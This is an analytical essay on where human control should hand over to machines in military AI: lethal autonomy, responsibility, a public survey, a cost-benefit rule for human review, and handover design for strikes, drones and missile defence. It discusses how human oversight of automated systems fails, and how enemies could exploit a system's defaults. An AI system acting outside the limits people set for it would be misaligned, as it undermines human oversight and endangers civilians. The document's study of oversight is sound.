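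*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth et al., 2026) objects that the standard assumes simple machines and a micromanaging operator. It proposes replacing control with command, borrowing from the military practice of mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to do the job. The objection is fair against anyone who wants a person to direct every step, but tracking and tracing don't require that.

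Mission command also depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem. The paper's answer to whether machines can meet a number of mission command's principles is "Yes and No". A lieutenant with orders to protect a port would probably see that a hospital ship in the harbour changes the task, but a commander would have to test whether software recognises this too.

### Speed, responsibility, dignity, civilian harm and escalation

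The case for speed is most extreme in "hyperwar", which John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology executive, redefined in 2017 as conflict in which human decisions are "almost entirely absent" from the decision loop. The American Security Project expects machines to take over tactical decisions while people keep the strategic ones. But a tactical decision can have strategic effects, as when a ship shoots down an airliner. A defender also doesn't have to automate everything just because its enemy has. If a drone swarm is 30 seconds away, software has to direct the guns, but there is time for a person to decide whether to bomb the factory that made the drones.

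Responsibility is harder to settle. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision himself. If a weapon chose the target, perhaps nobody decided to attack it, and most war crimes require intent or at least recklessness. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who proposes "war torts" for such cases. The state would be responsible for the harm even if no individual had the required intent, so victims could receive compensation without proving who was at fault. But a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, so war torts would work better alongside prosecutions than in place of them.

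*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes the problem as a gap in control and recommends putting less effort into finding someone to blame and more into building systems whose risk is morally acceptable. This could prevent deaths, which compensation can't do. But people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the civilians who bear it rarely take part in that decision.

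Requiring a signature can close the responsibility gap only on paper. The Cove describes commanders who must answer for recommendations from software they did not build or review and cannot fully audit. If such a commander has 90 seconds to decide and no access to the underlying images, the commander will be easy to blame for a mistake, even though the people who bought the software and set the deadline had far more influence over the mistake.

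The dignity argument for keeping decisions with humans doesn't depend on how often machines make mistakes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that critics such as the philosopher Robert Sparrow object to delegating the judgment to kill, as well as to the mistakes a machine might make. A person would die because a sensor reading matched a profile, without anyone having considered whether that person should die. An opponent can answer that a shell fired into a trench also kills people nobody has looked at, and that soldiers who kill out of hatred don't respect their victims either. The usual reply is that somebody chose to shell that trench at that moment and could have held fire. The argument is therefore strong against weapons that target people, but has little bearing on systems that intercept missiles.

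The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. A sensor can fail to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it, and attacking the soldier who is surrendering is a crime. This is partly why the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Supporters and opponents of autonomy both appeal to civilian harm. Supporters say that a machine has no fear and can wait to fire, since a force loses money but no soldiers if a drone is shot down while waiting. This can protect civilians only if a force programs its drones to wait. The ICRC warns that hacking, decoys and other countermeasures make weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. Accuracy on a test range is therefore weak evidence for either side.

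Automated forces could also escalate a crisis before their leaders can talk. Suppose two rival automated ships take turns responding to each other, each making a slightly stronger move after ten seconds. They would make six moves in a minute, while a call between their leaders might take ten minutes to arrange. Requiring a person to approve each move would slow the exchange. However, losing an uncrewed boat kills nobody, so a government may find it easier not to retaliate. It may also be more willing to send such boats into dangerous places, so it is unclear whether uncrewed forces would make war less likely.

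### What the public accepts

Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate, from 1 to 7, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine. The survey ran from late January to early March 2026, almost entirely before the American attack on Iran.

| Use of AI | Average of the nine country means | Lowest | Highest |
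|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.04 (Finland) | 5.50 (China) |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 (UK) | 5.47 (China) |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.71 (UK) | 5.52 (China) |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.67 (UK) | 5.41 (China) |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.45 (UK) | 5.40 (China) |
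| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 3.89 (UK) | 5.06 (Taiwan) |

Handing the whole task to a machine had little effect on support when nobody would die. Support was only 0.06 points lower for a machine that controlled jamming drones than for one that recommended evacuation routes, but 0.42 points lower for a machine that carried out attacks than for one that suggested them. The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, though its average support was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain.

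The same respondents strongly agreed that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, with averages from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. That is hard to reconcile with these results. The item about autonomous attack described a defence system, and some respondents may have assumed that whoever switched it on was in control. If so, the public may accept limits set beforehand as a form of human control, but the survey didn't test this.

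The survey's averages probably overstate support, because people with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to say they couldn't assess any of the six uses. In France, 28.5 per cent said this, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The best predictor of support for military AI in general was belief that AI benefits society. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy mattered mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have had more direct experience of these weapons.

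### When is human review worth the delay?

Some of the disagreement is about quantities, and a simple rule shows which ones matter. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *H* the harm each error would do. Let *r* be the share of correct cases that the reviewer wrongly rejects, *V* the value lost each time, and *D* the cost of the delay. Review pays when

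*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *r* × *V* + *D*

Suppose the machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, and each error does 100 units of harm. Review then prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of harm per case. If reviewers also reject 5 per cent of the correct cases, each worth 10 units, they lose 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.475 units per case. Review is worthwhile if the delay it causes does less than about 2.5 units of harm per case.

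| Case | Harm prevented | Value lost | Delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.0 | 0.475 | 2.5 |
| Reviewers catch only 10% of errors | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| The machine is wrong in only 1% of cases | 0.6 | 0.495 | 0.1 |
| Each error does 1,000 units of harm | 30 | 0.475 | 29.5 |

If reviewers catch only 10 per cent of errors, their review justifies almost no delay, and below 9.5 per cent it does more harm than good. Better software also weakens the case for review. It leaves fewer errors to catch, and experiments suggest that people check less carefully when a machine is usually right.

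The rule leaves out a lot, above all the law. A commander who has time to verify a target must do so even if the calculation comes out better without the check, and a good result in the calculation can't make an unlawful attack lawful. The rule also assumes that any harm can be traded against any other. With these numbers, one wrong attack counts the same as ten missed opportunities, so eleven more successful strikes would outweigh killing a family by mistake. Many people would reject that trade whatever the ratio, and the family has no say in setting it. The rule also ignores dignity and responsibility, and because it uses an average, it doesn't distinguish a thousand separate errors from one error that a thousand drones make at the same time.

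### Five cases

Five criteria help decide where control should pass between human and machine: the time available, whether anyone can reverse the action, how clear the target is, whether civilians are present, and how far one mistake could spread. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the other five, which a navy and a humanitarian organisation might weigh differently.

| Case | Time | Reversible? | Clarity of target | Civilians | Scale of a mistake | Who decides |
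|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence at sea | Seconds | No | High, away from air routes | Usually few | One aircraft or one ship | A person sets limits and switches it on, then supervises |
| Planned strike | Hours to months | No | Depends on the records | Often | A building, or a whole list | A person approves each target after a fresh check |
| Drone without a link | Seconds to minutes | No | Falls with time | Often unknown | One vehicle per drone | A person marks the target before the link fails |
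| Network isolation | Seconds | Mostly | Moderate | Affected if they use the service | One computer, unless repeated | Software acts on office computers; a person approves for critical ones |
| Nuclear use | Minutes or longer | No | Warnings can be false | Millions | Possibly global | People decide, and silence never means yes |

In missile defence, whether a person should review each shot depends on where the ship is. Suppose 5 per cent of the objects the software selects as targets are not missiles, and stopping a real missile is worth 500 units. Suppose also that reviewers catch 60 per cent of these errors but reject 5 per cent of the real missiles, and that the time they take lets another 10 per cent through. Review then causes 0.95 × 0.15 × 500 = 71 units of harm per object. If a wrong shot would destroy a cheap drone worth 100 units, review prevents only 3 units of harm, so the ship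 should fire automatically. If a wrong shot could hit an airliner, at 10,000 units, review prevents 300, so the captain should turn off automatic fire near air routes. In both cases, a person makes the important decision, whether to allow automatic fire, before any missile appears.

There is little excuse for approving a planned strike quickly, since a fixed target can usually wait for a fresh, independent image. The person should also decide twice, first when the target is added to the target list and again shortly before launch.

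A drone that loses its link is the most disputed of the five. If it finishes an attack on a tank its pilot has marked, it is still carrying out a human choice, but not if it searches for another tank. The ICRC's conditions might allow a search over an empty stretch of sea, for warships only and with a short time limit. They would not allow one in a town, and Ramos would agree. An army losing ground to heavy jamming will be hampered by that restriction every day. This is the best argument against it, although the army could spend more on links that resist jamming.

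For network isolation, the owner can let software cut off office computers at once, as in the air base example. But the owner should list in advance the computers that software may cut off only with a person's approval, such as those a radar or a hospital depends on.

The review rule gives no useful answer for nuclear weapons, because it multiplies an unknown error rate by a harm that nobody can sensibly quantify. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want an automatic response, but it could instead pass the authority to retaliate down a line of people. This keeps the deterrent without letting a false alarm start a war. Those people also need warnings from sources that don't share the same software.

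### The handover itself

Besides choosing the handover point, designers have to make sure the person can take over there. They have to work out what triggers the handover, what the person sees, how much time the person needs to take over, and what the system does if nobody responds.

The most obvious trigger for referring a target to a person is a low confidence score, say below 0.8. This trigger misses errors that receive a high score, so other triggers should not depend on the score. The system could stop for any building that normally has a civilian use, any record older than a year, any disagreement between two sensors, and any target outside the approved area. It could also refer one case in 20 at random, which would keep people in practice and show how often high-scoring cases are wrong.

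Control also passes from people to machines, and that step needs a deliberate action with a clear display of the result. In 2003, the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" status did not realise he was giving the computer permission to fire.

The Cove illustrates how little information a commander may have when authorising a strike. In its scenario, a commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's software at 2.47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 for the legal adviser. The article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each before deciding. Strikes above a set level of risk to civilians would also need a second officer's agreement.

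It also proposes five questions for the legal adviser. The first four cover whether evidence independent of the AI shows the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, where the data came from, and whether Australia's own rules allow the strike. The fifth is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. Nobody can investigate much in six seconds per question, so staff would need to prepare most of the answers in advance.

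Reading the score aloud ensures that the commander hears it, but not that the score is meaningful. A more useful display would also show how often targets with that score have turned out to be real in that region, the original image with its date, and any conflicting reports. The Cove's proposed warning about suspect training data would change the paperwork and perhaps trigger a later review, but it would not stop the strike. A stronger version would delay the strike until the commander had seen independent evidence.

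The time needed to take over determines how early the system must request a decision. Suppose an unidentified aircraft approaches at 250 metres a second, and an interceptor takes 30 seconds to reach it. The officer needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 45 to understand the situation, 20 to decide and 5 to give the order. With the interceptor's flight, that makes 105 seconds, so the request has to arrive while the aircraft is at least 26 kilometres away. If the system waits until the aircraft is 20 kilometres away, the officer has too little time to decide properly. The earlier missile, at 900 metres a second, would travel about 95 kilometres in the same 105 seconds, but the ship detected it at only 18 kilometres.

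These times assume that the officer is free. Suppose one officer supervises ten drones, each drone requests a decision every 40 minutes on average, and each decision takes two minutes. The officer is then busy half the time, so about half of the requests will arrive while the officer is handling another. With 20 drones, the officer has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. A force can use figures like these to set the number of drones per person, provided it measures them under stress.

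Sooner or later, nobody will answer a machine's request for a decision, because the officer is busy, asleep or dead, or because an enemy has jammed the link. The system should then default to whichever outcome is easier to repair. A planned strike doesn't go ahead, and a drone that has lost its marked target flies home or disarms itself. An office computer disconnected as suspicious stays disconnected, but the system calls a second analyst after an hour so that a false alarm doesn't shut the office for a week. Missile defence is the exception, because holding fire could lose the ship. It may fire without an answer, but only within limits a person has already set on where, when and at what. An enemy who learns the default will try to exploit it, by jamming drones that turn back or by flying decoys at guns that fire unattended, so commanders need to be able to change it during a campaign and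 must always know which default is in force.
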